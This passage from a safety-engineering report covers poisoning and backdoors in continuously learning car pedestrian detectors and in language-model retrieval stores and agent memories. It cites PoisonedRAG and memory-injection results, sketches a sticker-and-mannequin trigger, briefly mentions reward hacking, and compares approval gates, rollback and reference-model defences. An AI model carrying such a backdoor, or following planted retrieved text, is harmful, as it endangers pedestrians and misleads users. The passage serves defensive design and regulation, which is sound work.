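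The same problem could develop more slowly in a car. Suppose a detector adjusts its weights whenever the driver does not brake for something it reported as a person. Each time the car passes a mannequin beside the sticker, the driver carries on, and the detector becomes a little less likely to report a human shape beside that sticker. Nobody at the carmaker sees the resulting weights. Under all three tests, this is an attack on a product in use.

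Clause 8.4.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, on learning from the environment, covers reward hacking and safe exploration but not such an attacker. In reward hacking, a system finds an unintended way to score well. In ISO/IEC's example, a camera rewarded for detecting people follows them around and misses events elsewhere. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a system try new actions without causing harm while it learns.

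The report deals with poisoning under malicious inputs instead. Clause 8.5.3 covers malicious data injected during training as well as altered inputs during use, and Clause 10.3.5 notes that an attacker can design poison to get past local testing and leave "dormant problems" in the network. The report does not explain how this applies to a system whose training never ends. It warns more generally that systems that change their own behaviour can deviate from the original specification and are difficult to validate, and that developers should consider them "very carefully" before using them in safety-related roles.

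Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act also covers learning after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). Like the rest of Article 15, the rule affects cars only indirectly.

A feedback loop can carry a backdoor into later versions of a detector without further work from the attacker. If the supplier uses the current detector to label next year's recordings, people beside the sticker will have no boxes in the new dataset either. The carmaker could delete the original 100 images and still train the backdoor into the next version.

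The Act covers feedback loops under robustness and data poisoning under cybersecurity, in the next paragraph of the same article. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that both provisions require resilience against disruptions to performance. A company should therefore give both paragraphs to the same team, because an attacker can start a feedback loop that then continues by itself.

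### Fixed weights and a poisoned memory

An attacker can sometimes change a system's behaviour without modifying its weights. Many language-model systems search a store of documents for passages related to a question and add them to the model's input. Anyone who can edit the store can influence the answer. A document planted there resembles a backdoor because it has no effect until somebody asks a related question.

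In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five malicious texts per target question to databases containing millions of texts. Language models that retrieved from these databases gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), by Dong and colleagues, showed that an attacker can similarly plant harmful notes in an agent's memory of past conversations using only queries to the agent.

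A car whose model has fixed weights can still depend on outside data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a function that uses a map to check whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the steering wheel. In their example, the car must synchronise its map with a central server at least every 24 hours. If it can't, full automation stays off until the car gets an update or confirms the boundary with an offline map. This rule protects against old or missing maps, but a recent map altered by an attacker would still satisfy it.

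The weights test doesn't help with a poisoned document or map, because the weights never change. The gate test works if the approved version includes everything that determines the system's behaviour. For example, a hospital's dosing guidelines are part of the approved version if the hospital freezes them, checks them and releases them with the model. They are not part of it if staff can add a guideline that affects the next patient's dose, however carefully the hospital tested the model.

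### Why the gate is the best boundary

The table applies the tests to each case. "Development" means the test classifies the attack as development-time, and "use" means it does not.

| Case | Data test | Weights test | Gate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset poisoned before first training | Development | Development | Development |
| Staged fleet recordings used for an approved release | Use | Development | Development |
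| Federated model sent straight to the cars | Use | Development | Use |
| Federated model tested and approved first | Use | Development | Development |
| Model that adapts during use | Use | Use | Use |
| Documents poisoned before an approved release | Development | No answer | Development |
| Documents poisoned after release | Use | No answer | Use |

The gate test is the most useful because safety evidence, such as test results, scans and build records, applies to one fixed set of weights. Having a fixed version helps even when the gate fails to catch a backdoor. After a crash, investigators can load the approved detector, replay the recording and see the same miss, and the carmaker knows which other cars are affected.

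If each car learns separately, its weights depend on where it has been, and a test result may no longer apply a day later. ISO/IEC likewise say that continuous improvement undermines verification because behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" version. To reproduce a failure exactly, investigators might need all the data the car had learned from since release. At ten frames per second and an hour of driving a day, that is about 13 million frames a year for one car.

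Such a failure is still classified as systematic, because the learning rule is fixed software, the same inputs in the same order would produce the same weights, and only a change to the design would prevent a repeat. But a safety case also needs evidence that the developers have controlled systematic failures, and most of that evidence depends on a verified baseline. Without one, the carmaker has very little evidence about the weights that caused the failure.

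The same mannequins count as a development-time attack at one carmaker and an attack in use at another, even though the attacker did the same thing in both cases. The distinction is justified because the first carmaker had a chance to inspect the result before anyone depended on it.

A more serious weakness is that a gate can formally exist without being effective. Suppose a supplier retrains its detector every night, runs the same test set and automatically releases the new version if the score doesn't drop. A dormant backdoor would pass every time. The gate test only classifies attacks, so the carmaker still has to judge whether the checks at the gate are adequate.

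IEC 61508 already makes a similar distinction. Its 2010 edition does not recommend dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during operation, at SIL 2 or above. ISO/IEC apply the idea to AI by separating an individual robot that changes its own weights from regular updates that a company manages through a process. They note that the entry on dynamic reconfiguration is under review for future editions, so the advice could change.

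### Rollback, reference models and limits on learning

A carmaker that discovers poisoned field data can return its cars to an earlier version of the trained model. Hawkins lists measures for insufficiencies "revealed after deployment" among the design-phase objectives of ISO/PAS 8800. Rollback has to be designed in advance, because the carmaker must keep earlier versions, know which data each was trained on, and be able to install them safely.

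Suppose staged recordings entered the training set in March and somebody finds them in September. Going back to the February version removes the backdoor but also six months of improvements, possibly including a fix for detecting people in wheelchairs. The supplier must also remove the recordings from the dataset, or the next training run may restore the backdoor. Rollback doesn't help with the original 100 images, because they have affected every version since the first. The carmaker would need to retrain from clean data or disable the function.

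A frozen reference model can help to detect harmful learning earlier. The car keeps the last approved detector and compares its output with that of the version that is learning. The comparison must use the approved detector rather than yesterday's weights. If the miss rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day and the alarm requires a change of more than 1 point, comparisons with the previous day's weights will never raise it, although the miss rate will be 10 points higher after 100 days. A comparison with the approved detector would raise the alarm after 11 days.

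Averages may hide a backdoor that is triggered by only one sticker, so the car should also compare the outputs of the learning version and the approved reference version frame by frame. If the reference detects a person and the learning version does not, the car can act on the reference's output. This protects only against harmful behaviour learned since approval.

Limits on learning can restore something close to a verified baseline. Suppose the car may adjust only its camera's brightness correction, which has 21 possible values. The supplier can test the detector at all 21, so an attacker who manipulates the learning process can only move the car to a setting the supplier has tested. The tests could still miss a backdoor already in the weights, but the attacker could not add a new one through the brightness setting.

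Verifying every combination becomes impractical as the number of adjustable settings grows. Ten settings with 21 values each have about 17 trillion combinations, and a neural network has millions of weights. If the supplier cannot verify the whole range, the car should keep its approved weights for emergency braking and save its recorded data for the next release.
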